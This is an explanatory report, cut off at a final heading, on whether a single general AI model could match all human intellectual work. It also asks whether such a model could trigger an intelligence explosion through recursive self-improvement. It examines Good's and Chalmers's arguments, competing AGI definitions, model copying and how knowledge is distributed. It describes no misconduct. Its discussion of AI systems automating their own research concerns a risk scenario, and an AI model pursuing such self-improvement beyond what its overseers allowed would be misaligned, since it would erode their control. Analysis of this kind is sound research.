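# Could a single general AI model match all human intellectual work and trigger an intelligence explosion?

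## The two claims and where they come from

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all fields of that work. Two different claims imply that the gap between them is small.

The breadth claim is that a general AI model would be superintelligent from its first day, because it could do a wider range of work than any person. Nobody practises medicine, patent law, number theory and chip design all to a professional standard, so societies divide that work among millions of specialists, whereas a single model could do all of it. The explosion claim is that such a model would also accelerate AI progress. Since it could do all intellectual work, it could do AI research and build a better system, which would be better still at the research,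 and progress would keep accelerating.

Popular accounts tend to combine the two claims. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* discusses what would separate a system with flexible, humanlike reasoning from superintelligence. It cites the vast reading and working memory of today's models, then moves immediately to what such a system might do to its own code. A reader who accepts the first point can easily accept the second as well, though it needs its own argument.

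### Good's argument and its hidden premise

That argument is sixty years old. The statistician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He then needed one more sentence to reach what he called an intelligence explosion. Spelled out, the inference runs like this:

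1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity (by definition).
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine. So that machine can design one better than itself.
5. Its successor is in the same position, and so is the successor's successor.

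Step 4 is a gloss by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) in *The Singularity*. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's passage only implies the repetition in step 5. Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He wrongly expected the machine to exist by 2000, but that error does not affect his inference, which concerns only what would happen if somebody built one.

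Steps 1 to 4 are hard to fault if one accepts the definition. Step 5 is the problem, because "better" can mean only slightly better. Getting from a chain of improvements to an explosion requires assuming that the improvements do not shrink. Chalmers made this assumption explicit as the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

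The outcome depends on whether the gains shrink from one generation to the next. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the level after *n* generations is 1.1ⁿ times the original, and the forty-ninth generation passes one hundred times the starting point. Chalmers himself describes a way this could fail, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, halving each time. Every machine in that series is still more intelligent than its designer, as Good supposed, but the product 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … levels off at about 1.21, or 21% above the starting point.

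Chalmers lists other ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have a ceiling not far above the human level, but he finds this unlikely because it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached it. More intelligent systems might also not be better designers. He worries more about diminishing returns, and replies that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing's designs led to the computer while the average person's led to nothing important. But this comparison only suggests that ability matters a great deal when a field is young and its big ideas are still undiscovered. The thesis requires ability to keep producing gains at the same rate after earlier generations have found the easy ideas.

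The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which the argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure (a logarithmic one, say) on which it fails. So "proportionate" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scale. Much recent modelling avoids the problem, as Ord describes, by tracking how efficiently AI systems use computing power instead of how intelligent they are. This makes the premise testable, but Ord remarks that such a model describes an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and does not model the growth of intelligence itself.

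Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build models of this kind and dispute Good's "unquestionably". In their models, an explosion does not necessarily follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop has to wait for something that AI systems cannot supply.

### Earlier and later versions

Turing, a forerunner of Good, warned in 1951 that "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). In that passage, he does not describe a loop of self-improvement.

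Ray Solomonoff, one of the early AI researchers, added speed to the argument in 1985. If human-level AI systems design computer chips, faster chips speed up the designers, and the design cycle gets shorter. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a compact version in 1996, which Chalmers quotes. In it, computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the workers experience time. Once the workers are AI systems running on those computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four years, so infinitely many doublings would have to fit within that time. Chalmers distinguishes this "speed explosion" from Good's intelligence explosion. Either could happen without the other, though they would work well together.

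The name "singularity" for these ideas comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who introduced it in a 1983 opinion article and popularized it with the essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). John von Neumann had already used the word in conversation to describe accelerating technological progress in general, but Vinge's essay treated greater-than-human intellect as the essential part.

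The phrase now most common among AI researchers is recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky popularised it from 2001 on, and Cunningham and colleagues think he plausibly coined it. They also complain, fairly, that writers use it inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. A usable definition between these two is that AI systems do part or all of the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Recursive self-improvement in this sense need not lead to an explosion, because it might speed up progress only modestly, or the gains might dwindle.

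For decades, the idea was discussed mostly outside universities. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that academics had largely ignored Good's article and that the discussion had moved to internet forums, popular books and independent workshops. More recently, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an urgent matter for governments. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

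### Training, weights, tokens and copies

Good wrote about machines in the abstract. Today the two claims are about AI models, and some details of how companies make and run these models matter for both.

The systems behind ChatGPT or Claude are language models, which are very large mathematical functions that take in text and put out text. A huge number of adjustable values, called weights, determine what the model does. To train the model, a computer gives it an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Later stages of training reward the model for solving problems, but they also work by adjusting weights. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. The finished model is stored as a set of files full of numbers.

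Running the model means loading those numbers onto chips and computing with them. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of text about the length of a short word. It takes in the tokens so far, computes which token might come next, adds one to the text and repeats the process. A token count therefore roughly measures the amount of a model's output, but not its quality.

Anyone with a model's weights can load them onto a thousand machines, whereas each new surgeon takes many years to train. Copies of the model start out identical and differ only in what each has read and written since. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind analysis by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists copying among the main advantages of digital over biological intelligence, because an operator can duplicate a system without loss, including the contents of its memory, and can pause and resume it as needed.

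Running a model usually doesn't change its weights, so a model that makes a discovery in AI research doesn't become more capable as a result. A person or another system has to put the finding into the code or data, then train or adjust a model with it. The term "self-improvement" is therefore slightly misleading, because the process is mostly one of building successor models.

Copying also changes Good's argument. Good described a single machine that is better at design than its makers, whereas Chan and colleagues describe a workforce. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they increase the effective number of researchers, and this larger workforce produces better systems, which enlarge it again. Improved software can be used in the research almost at once, while improved chips require years of manufacturing and construction. In this version, progress might accelerate through numbers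 and speed, even if each copy were hardly more intelligent than the last. Solomonoff had also recognized this when discussing a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers.

### Why neither claim implies the other

Good's definition covers a broad range of intellectual activities, but his inference uses only one of them, designing machines. It doesn't depend on skill at law or medicine. This suggests that either claim could be true without the other.

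If a model equaled the best specialist in every field, including AI research, the breadth claim would be true. Whether an intelligence explosion followed would depend on how much the model's research improved its successors. If successive gains were 10%, 5% and 2.5%, the model would help build some better successors, but the process would level off. The world would then have an extremely useful general AI, and progress would continue at roughly the pace that other inputs, such as new chips and money, allowed.

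An intelligence explosion might start without general AI, from a model that is good at AI research and mediocre at nearly everything else. Chalmers argues that the loop needs only a self-amplifying capacity, one whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems with that capacity. He suggests programming ability as a candidate, and adds that the process could in principle begin with a system whose overall intelligence is far below the human level. The abilities that people care about would rise with the self-amplifying one only if the two are correlated, or if the improved designers can build systems that have those abilities. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow from broad capabilities, noting that AI systems might improve rapidly at optimising the benchmarks of AI research without getting much better at other economically valuable work.

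The claims are still related. A model that could do *all* intellectual work could do every intellectual task in AI research, so no step would have to wait for a human to think. That would remove one obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but not the obstacle of diminishing returns. Evidence for one claim therefore gives only limited support to the other. High marks in fifty academic subjects are little help in judging whether doubling research effort would double progress, and a sharp rise in the speed of AI research is weak evidence that the resulting model could run a clinical trial.

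### Two meanings of "intelligence explosion"

A last source of confusion is that researchers define "intelligence explosion" differently. Chan and colleagues use it to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time, as in Yudkowsky's series of doublings. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the milder event, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human staff or computing power for training.

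If AI research ran at twelve times its present pace for a year and then slowed back down, it would make twelve years of progress in one. That would be an intelligence explosion in the broader sense but not in the stricter one. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. He argues that equations containing one may fit the facts for a while but will probably stop fitting before the date when they predict infinite growth. He also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at any finite time. Settling the dispute about infinity would therefore leave open most of what people want to know, so from here on "intelligence explosion" has the broader meaning, and "the stricter sense" refers to growth to infinity. Journalists use "singularity" much more loosely. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines it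 as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. Even a slight speed-up of AI research by AI would meet that definition.

### The order of the questions

The order of the questions matters because most of the answers depend on earlier ones. The report first sets a standard of comparison, since matching a median adult is very different from matching a whole research institute. The breadth claim then depends on how much human knowledge one model can hold and how well the model does against experts across many fields. The number of copies connects this claim to the explosion claim, because many copies of a competent model might together outdo any person, and the same copies would do the research. The report next calculates whether the loop sustains itself, which tests Chalmers's premise against data. It then covers the bottlenecks that a simple calculation omits, and estimates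 of how fast and how far an explosion could run. The AI laboratories' own measurements give some idea of how strong the loop is now. The last question is whether any of this requires one general model, or whether narrower systems could do it together.

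## Choosing what counts as matching all human intellectual work

People who disagree about whether an AI system matches human intellectual work are often comparing it with different humans. The same model might beat most adults on a general knowledge test but prepare a worse tax return than an average tax accountant. Whether it has "matched humans" depends on which group we compare it with, so we have to choose that group before we assess any evidence.

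Five yardsticks cover most of what people have in mind. From weakest to strongest:

1. One educated adult: the system has the general mental abilities of a person with a good education.
2. The expert in each field: the system does a radiologist's work as well as a radiologist and a patent lawyer's work as well as a patent lawyer, one field at a time.
3. Any job on demand: the system can learn work that it could not do before, including jobs that don't exist yet.
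4. Total output: the system does the work of all intellectual workers together, in the quantities that they now produce.
5. Total output plus institutions: the system also takes over from the firms, universities, journals and courts that decide who works on what, check the results and pass them on.

The ranking is approximate, since a system might have all of today's expertise but be unable to learn anything new, or learn quickly but start out knowing little. Learning ranks above expertise because jobs change, and a system limited to today's skills would gradually fall behind the people it had matched. Published definitions also tend to be too strict in one respect and too lax in another. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes the forecasting site Metaculus for this, because its definition includes robotics but doesn't require long projects or new scientific insights. A model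 could meet the intellectual part of that definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

### One educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its tests are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. They cover ten broad abilities from the theory, such as general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI.

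Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a total score of 27% and GPT-5 57%. Both models are now old, but their uneven scores across abilities are still instructive. GPT-5 earned all ten points for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the score for each ability along with the total.

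A system could get a perfect score without being able to practise a single skilled profession, because the knowledge tests cover only what most well-educated people have come across. The paper explicitly excludes the combined knowledge of all such people and describes its target as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

Google DeepMind researchers propose a similar plan in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). They divide cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and social cognition. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people the system outperforms. Several faculties, including learning, still lack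 good tests.

Burnell and colleagues also point out that even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. If one adult in 10,000 works in a given speciality, a sample of 1,000 people will usually include nobody from it. A system could therefore outperform everyone in the sample without being compared with a specialist in that field.

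### The expert in each field

An older Google DeepMind paper, *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), better known as "Levels of AGI", uses a different comparison group. It ranks a system against adults who have the relevant skill, so only people fluent in English count when the task is writing English. A general system is "Competent" (Level 2) if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of these people on most cognitive tasks. Level 3, "Expert", requires the 90th percentile, and Level 4, "Exceptional", requires the 99th. At Level 5, which the paper defines as artificial superintelligence, the system outperforms 100% of humans.

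Morris and colleagues think Level 2 best fits many earlier definitions of AGI. So on their scale, a system can be an AGI even if half the people who practise each skill are better at it. It may also fail some tasks altogether, since they expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%. They judge a system by what it could do, even if nobody has put it to work, because legal or social obstacles might delay its use.

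OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition belongs with the expert yardstick, since the people who do valuable work are mostly trained for it, but the charter doesn't specify which humans or how much work counts as "most". Morris and colleagues judge that the definition fits their Level 4 better than Level 2. On its page *Our vision for the future of AGI*, OpenAI has also used the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans", which has no economic test. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published this year put less emphasis on AGI than the 2018 charter did.

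The most demanding of these definitions comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and successful forecasters. It requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The word "every" makes this definition much harder to meet than the charter's "most", since falling short in a single occupation would disqualify a system.

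The institute's experts gave a median forecast of 2050 for the year when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, assuming it happens before 2100. Anyone who quotes that date should also quote the definition, because a footnote to the same survey describes the milestone differently, as exceeding top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In a profession of 100,000 people, 10,000 would still outperform a system at the 90th percentile, so the two definitions could be met years apart.

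### Any job on demand, and whether humans are general

Some researchers think the test should be whether a system can learn new tasks, not whether it already has a list of skills. Morris and colleagues quote the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who describes AGI as an AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". To test this ability, a tester would have to choose jobs the system hasn't been trained to do, give it what a new employee would get (manuals, practice cases, a supervisor's corrections), and measure how long it takes to become competent.

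In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the time a system takes to learn new tasks as their main measure. Their target is a system that can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They argue that learning speed can be measured, whereas performance-based definitions, such as OpenAI's, require an ever-growing set of tests.

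Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who until recently worked at Meta, co-wrote the paper, which continues an argument he had in December 2025 with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, but humans are highly specialised and only feel general. He gave the example of chess, where playing well means searching through a huge number of possible continuations. Human memory is too small for that, he said, so even the best players are much worse than a computer.

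Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he called brains approximate Turing machines, meaning they resemble the idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step calculation. Such a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. On chess, he thought it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all.

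Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if brains are approximate Turing machines, which they doubt, real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This seems right, but it doesn't refute Hassabis, who was talking about what the architecture could learn without those limits.

The dispute makes little difference to the expert yardstick, because a system has to match whatever intellectual work humans do, whether or not the human mind is general in some deeper sense. It matters more for learning, because "given enough time" is a very weak condition. A system that needed fifty years to learn bookkeeping would satisfy Hassabis's description, but nobody would employ it. The dispute also bears on how far a system could surpass humans. If LeCun is right that the best chess player is only good by human standards, the same may be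 true of the best mathematician, and a system that equalled every expert could still be far from the limits of what is possible.

LeCun's and Hassabis's views of human generality don't determine their views of current AI. The Decoder later reported that LeCun believes a system shows real intelligence when it solves new problems without prior training, so he suggests that today's language models aren't intelligent. Hassabis defends the idea of general intelligence, but in January he too called the systems of the time "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

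### Total output and institutions

A system that does each job well may still be too slow, too expensive or too scarce to do all the work. The forecasting group FutureSearch comes closest to the total-output yardstick with a definition it uses to compare forecasts: "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that makes human labour, including physical tasks, economically obsolete.

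Even these definitions don't specify how much work AI must do. If an AI system did legal work better and more cheaply than lawyers, firms would want to use it everywhere, but they would need enough chips to run it. The Forecasting Research Institute's cost limit is an even weaker guide to how much work AI would do, because a system that cost four times as much as a lawyer would stay within the limit but replace very few lawyers.

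None of the definitions above includes institutions. To meet a standard that did, a system would have to show that it can both do work and organise it. For example, it might run a research programme for several years, choosing the projects, dividing up the work, catching its own errors and stopping what fails. Its results could then be compared with those of a good institute. Some functions of institutions don't depend on ability. A court's ruling settles a dispute because people accept the court's authority, and an AI system wouldn't acquire that authority by reasoning better than the judges.

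### Is general AI already superintelligence?

Suppose a system meets the expert yardstick in full, so that it equals the best specialist in every field. The argument that it is already superintelligent goes like this:

1. The system equals the best expert in every field.
2. No person masters more than a few fields, because a lifetime is too short.
3. So whichever person one picks, the system is better in nearly every field and no worse in the rest.
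4. A system that is better than every person in nearly every field is superintelligent.

The first three steps hold if such a system exists. The fourth relies on an ambiguity in the word "humans" in the definition of superintelligence that Hendrycks and colleagues take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). If "humans" means each person individually, the system qualifies, because it beats the cardiologist at law and number theory and the lawyer at cardiology. It doesn't qualify if "humans" means the best people in each domain, because in cardiology it is only as good as the best cardiologist.

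Morris and colleagues adopt the stricter reading, since their Level 5 requires a system to do a wide range of tasks better than any human can. Good's definition is just as strict, because it includes whatever the cleverest person does best. The four steps produce a system that only matches the best human designers of AI, so they fall short of the machine that Good's argument needs. It doesn't yet follow that this system will design something better than those designers can.

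Bostrom's book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance greatly exceeds that of any existing organisation or other thinking system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, so it can solve problems that people might never solve, however fast they thought.

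A system that equals every expert isn't automatically superintelligent in any of the three forms. But more hardware and better organisation might be enough to make it a speed or collective superintelligence, without any new kind of ability. If the same model ran a thousand times faster than a person, it would be a speed superintelligence, and a very large number of copies that worked well together might be a collective one. Quality superintelligence is different, because a thousand competent physicists are not necessarily equivalent to one Einstein, and no larger number obviously would be.

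A system can also do excellent work but only in a narrow range. Scientific American describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned the board game Go purely by playing against itself. Within days it could defeat earlier versions that had beaten the world's best players. It was far better than any human at Go but was no use for anything else.

Someone who equates general AI with superintelligence has to concede that the system, as described, would have no insight beyond the reach of the best specialist, and that its advantage over any one person would be its breadth of knowledge. The usual reply is that breadth produces insight, since a solution in one field may help solve a problem in another, and no human knows both. That is plausible, but teams of specialists already find some of these connections, and how many remain is an empirical question.

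No human has ever matched experts in every field, so calling a system that does so merely "human-level" would be misleading. AI progress is also unlikely to stop at exactly expert level in every field, because AI abilities are uneven. GPT-5, for example, scored ten points for mathematics and zero for memory storage. By the time a system's weakest field reached expert level, its strongest would probably be well beyond it. Morris and colleagues note that a Competent AGI may already be superhuman at some tasks. So although the distinction between general AI and superintelligence is sound by definition, real systems may never spend much time between the two.

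### One system, five verdicts

The yardsticks give very different results for a weaker system that is easier to imagine. Suppose we know only that a model performs at the level of the median expert in 100 fields.

The AI model has more knowledge and professional skill than one educated adult, so it probably passes that comparison. An average radiologist must have a working memory and be able to learn, but an AI system may reach the same diagnostic accuracy with a serious gap in one of these abilities. On the scale used by Hendrycks and colleagues, complete failure in one of the ten abilities would limit a system's score to 90%.

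When the model is compared with experts, whether it qualifies depends on the definition. Morris and colleagues would class it as a Competent AGI if the 100 fields amount to most cognitive tasks. It fails the Forecasting Research Institute's test in all 100 fields, because it performs at the median and the test requires the 90th percentile. If each field has 10,000 practitioners, 5,000 in each are better than the model at their own jobs. That is half a million people in total, though none of them could do the other 99 jobs.

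We don't know whether it can learn any job on demand. Its developers may have trained it on vast amounts of material from those 100 fields, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do in a 101st. To find out, someone would have to choose a new field and time how long the model takes to learn it.

To match the total output of the 100 fields, the model would have to do the work of the million people they employ. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a copy working nonstop at human speed would replace about 4.4 people. Matching the total would take nearly 230,000 copies. Faster copies would reduce the number and frequent errors would increase it, but the model's test results aren't enough to determine either effect.

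The institutional yardstick requires yet another kind of evidence. The example gives no reason to think that all those copies could set priorities or catch one another's mistakes, since identical copies may well share the same blind spots.

### The usual error

The most common mistake is to show that a model meets a weak standard and then draw conclusions that follow only from a strong one. For example, someone calls a model AGI because it outperforms the average graduate, then concludes that it can replace a research institute because AGI is supposed to do all human intellectual work. Outperforming the average graduate doesn't show that a model can do the work of a whole organisation.

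Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a definition based on performance. It failed under three others, including the Hendrycks definition, which also uses a well-educated adult as the standard but requires the whole range of abilities. The result was unclear under an economic definition because there was no evidence about whether the systems replace labour. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are weak evidence today. But they show how people can agree on what a system can do and still disagree on whether it is AGI.

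The easiest way to catch the error is to look for words that change between the evidence and the conclusion. "An adult" may become "humans", or "many tasks" may become "all work". Sometimes the conclusion includes a claim about cost or quantity that the evidence didn't cover. People also make the mistake in reverse when they point out that no AI system could run a hospital and conclude that none has the abilities of an educated adult.

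To match all human intellectual work, a single model would have to perform at least as well as experts in every field. To replace those specialists, it would also have to match their total output. Expert-level performance in AI research alone might be enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, provided the system could do enough of that research and keep the work organised.

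## Asking how much human knowledge one model can hold

A model that equalled the best expert in every field would have to know what all of those experts know, which is more than any person has ever known. Some of the limits on a person's knowledge are specific to humans, such as the length of a working life, but others would apply to any system, however large its memory. To judge whether one model could match every expert, we have to separate the two kinds of limit.

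### Why people divide up knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Jones (2008) argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors has to learn more before it can add anything. Inventors can study longer or specialise more narrowly, but either choice reduces what each can do alone, so they rely more on teams. In the 2005 version of the paper, Jones tested six predictions of this theory on data about individual inventors and found evidence consistent with all six. Over time, inventors became older at their first patent, moved between technical fields less often, and had more co-inventors on each patent.

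In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning of the economy. Besides scientific knowledge, he wrote, there is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", and almost everyone has some that nobody else has. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo ships would otherwise sail half empty. Facts like this soon go out of date. A central office that turns them into statistics also has to lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should decide, using market prices to learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy.

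The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is riding a bicycle. To stay upright, a cyclist steers into a series of curves, and a formula relates the sharpness of each curve to the rider's speed and angle of tilt. Cyclists follow the formula without knowing it, and someone who had only memorised it would still fall off.

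Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna, who study how cultures evolve, think some knowledge belongs to a population more than to any of its members. They call such a population a collective brain. In Henrich's 2004 model, learners copy the most skilled person they can find. Most do worse than their teacher, but occasionally someone does better. In a large population this happens often enough to make up for the copying errors, but in a small one a difficult skill gradually decays. Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Tasmanians later stopped making bone tools and catching fish, which Henrich attributed to having too few people left to learn from.

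Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues disputed this in 2016, arguing that the archaeological record doesn't support a general link between population size and the complexity of tools. The Tasmanians might have given up fishing because other food gave them more for their effort.

A laboratory experiment by Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues (2014) gives the theory better support. It divided 100 participants between two conditions, each with ten "generations" of five people. Participants tried to reproduce a picture with image-editing software they didn't know, then wrote advice for the next generation. In one condition each newcomer could learn from one predecessor, and in the other from all five. Performance improved over the generations only in the condition with five teachers. By the last generation, everyone in that condition did better than everyone in the other. The experiment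 shows that the mechanism can work, but we can't infer what happened in Tasmania from ten short rounds of photo editing.

### What training can and cannot supply

Storage space is probably not the main limit on how much one model can know. In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) trained small models on invented biographies and measured how many facts they could reproduce. They estimated that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than the contents of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. But the models reached this capacity only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times during training. With 100 appearances, capacity fell by about half. A fact that appears in one obscure thesis may therefore leave little trace in a model trained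 on that thesis.

How much human knowledge a model could acquire depends on where that knowledge is. Published text is the easiest to acquire because companies can train models on textbooks, journals and manuals, and a running model can look up what it doesn't remember.

A model can read laboratory notebooks, company files and records of failed experiments as easily as public text, but their owners usually keep them private. An owner may let a model read them for a particular job but not let anyone train on them. The model's weights then stay the same, so a copy working for another customer has no access to the information.

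A model trained on text may be able to learn the skills Polanyi described, which experts have but can't explain, if it has enough examples of their work or can practise with feedback, as AlphaGo Zero did with Go. Language models learned to write grammatical sentences from examples, much as people do, although nobody gave them a complete set of grammatical rules. Skills that require practice with the hands are the hardest for a model to learn. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the biochemical engineer Yuval Elani of Imperial College London said that a robot in a biology laboratory would need to do the "fiddly one-off experimental tasks" that good students do almost by instinct. He thinks robotics is not close to this.

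A lack of practical knowledge can also cause problems in work done on a computer. Luebbert's *agents in biology* describes a test in which AI agents, including Claude and GPT, had to retrieve genetic sequences from NCBI Virus, a database that virologists use. The data were available, but even the strongest models weren't accurate enough to build reliable datasets. Their accuracy rose to nearly 100% when Luebbert's team gave them a tool built for the task, which put the know-how into software that every agent could use.

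Training can't give a model Hayek's local facts, because they keep changing, and a model that takes three months to train is already out of date when it is released. Its operators can connect it to stock records, sensors and messages, but someone must first notice the relevant fact, record it and agree to share it. An AI system might still do better than Hayek's planners, because a copy working in each warehouse could use the details directly, without anyone having to reduce them to statistics for a distant office.

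The remaining kind is knowledge that nobody has yet. Some of it follows from things people already know, so a model could reach it by reasoning, as when it proves a new theorem. Some lies in data that people have collected but never examined closely. The rest requires new experiments or observations, whether a model or a person is doing the research.

Training a model on "all text" does not give it all human knowledge, though people often assume it does. In a hospital, a model may have better knowledge of a drug's published guidelines than any doctor, but it can't tell staff that the ward ran out of the drug this morning unless someone connects it to the ward's records. It also won't have the findings of the hospital's confidential audit, and reading about injections won't enable it to find a vein in a dehydrated patient. Whether a model has the knowledge for a job depends on where that knowledge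 is recorded and whether the model has access to it. A missing document doesn't prove that the model couldn't do the job, because it might be able to if given the document.

### Lee's argument for many AIs

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks that the distribution of knowledge will prevent any single AI from being best at everything. He argued this in late 2023 in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. Models were much weaker then, but his reasoning doesn't depend on how capable they were.

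Lee begins with chess, where the best program had a rating of 3545 and the best human, Magnus Carlsen, 2839. Programs got so far ahead through better algorithms and more computing power, which worked because chess has simple rules and players can see the whole board. In most other work, Lee argues, knowledge matters at least as much as computing power, and it isn't interchangeable. The same chips can run any program, but extensive knowledge of French literature won't help an AI system design a rocket. Rocket companies know most about rockets and chip companies know most about chips, so he expects the best AI in each field to come from those companies or their partners, and he cites Hayek in support. He accepts that AI systems may eventually surpass humans at almost all cognitive tasks, but not that a single system will do so.

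However, a single model can learn about both French literature and rockets if its weights have enough room for both. Because knowledge is not interchangeable, a model has to learn each field separately, but this doesn't require a different model for each field. Lee's stronger argument is about ownership, since a rocket company has good reason to keep its test data from competitors. But the company could give a general model access to its files without giving up the data. It would then have a better AI for rocket design than its rivals have, built on a model that anyone could use. Knowledge and power would still be widely distributed, as Lee expects, even if one model did the work in every field.

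Companies are trying both approaches. According to R&D World, Anthropic's product for scientists adds tools and database connections to its existing Claude models, while OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind specifically for biological reasoning. A general model may also save users from mastering specialist software. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude can reduce the time and computational expertise needed for complex scientific tasks, though Anthropic is describing its own product. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is an example on Lee's side. According to Scripps News, its strength comes from a narrow collection of data that scientists built up over decades.

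Lee also thinks performance on many tasks will plateau around the human level. He imagines a physics student who reaches the frontier of her subject after 20 textbooks. Reading 200 wouldn't give her a superhuman understanding of physics, because the other 180 mostly repeat what she already knows. This seems right for a single subject. But a model that reads 20 textbooks in each of 100 subjects has read 2,000 books with much less repetition. Lee's example therefore gives a reason to expect limits on the depth of knowledge a model can get from text, but almost no reason to expect limits on its breadth.

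Human limits matter most for breadth. If a person needs ten years to reach the frontier of one field, they would need 1,000 years to reach it in 100 fields. Training a model takes months, and every copy starts with what the model learned. Jones's burden of knowledge is therefore much lighter for a model. People in different fields also have to explain things to one another slowly, in words, while a single model can use those fields in the same calculation. Copies might also pool what they learn.

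Models also have limits. Lee compares a language model in training to a poor learner who needs thousands of documents to grasp a topic, although he expects this to improve. A system like GPT-5, which can't retain what it learns at work, would also miss much of the knowledge people gain on the job.

### Does holding every field produce new ideas?

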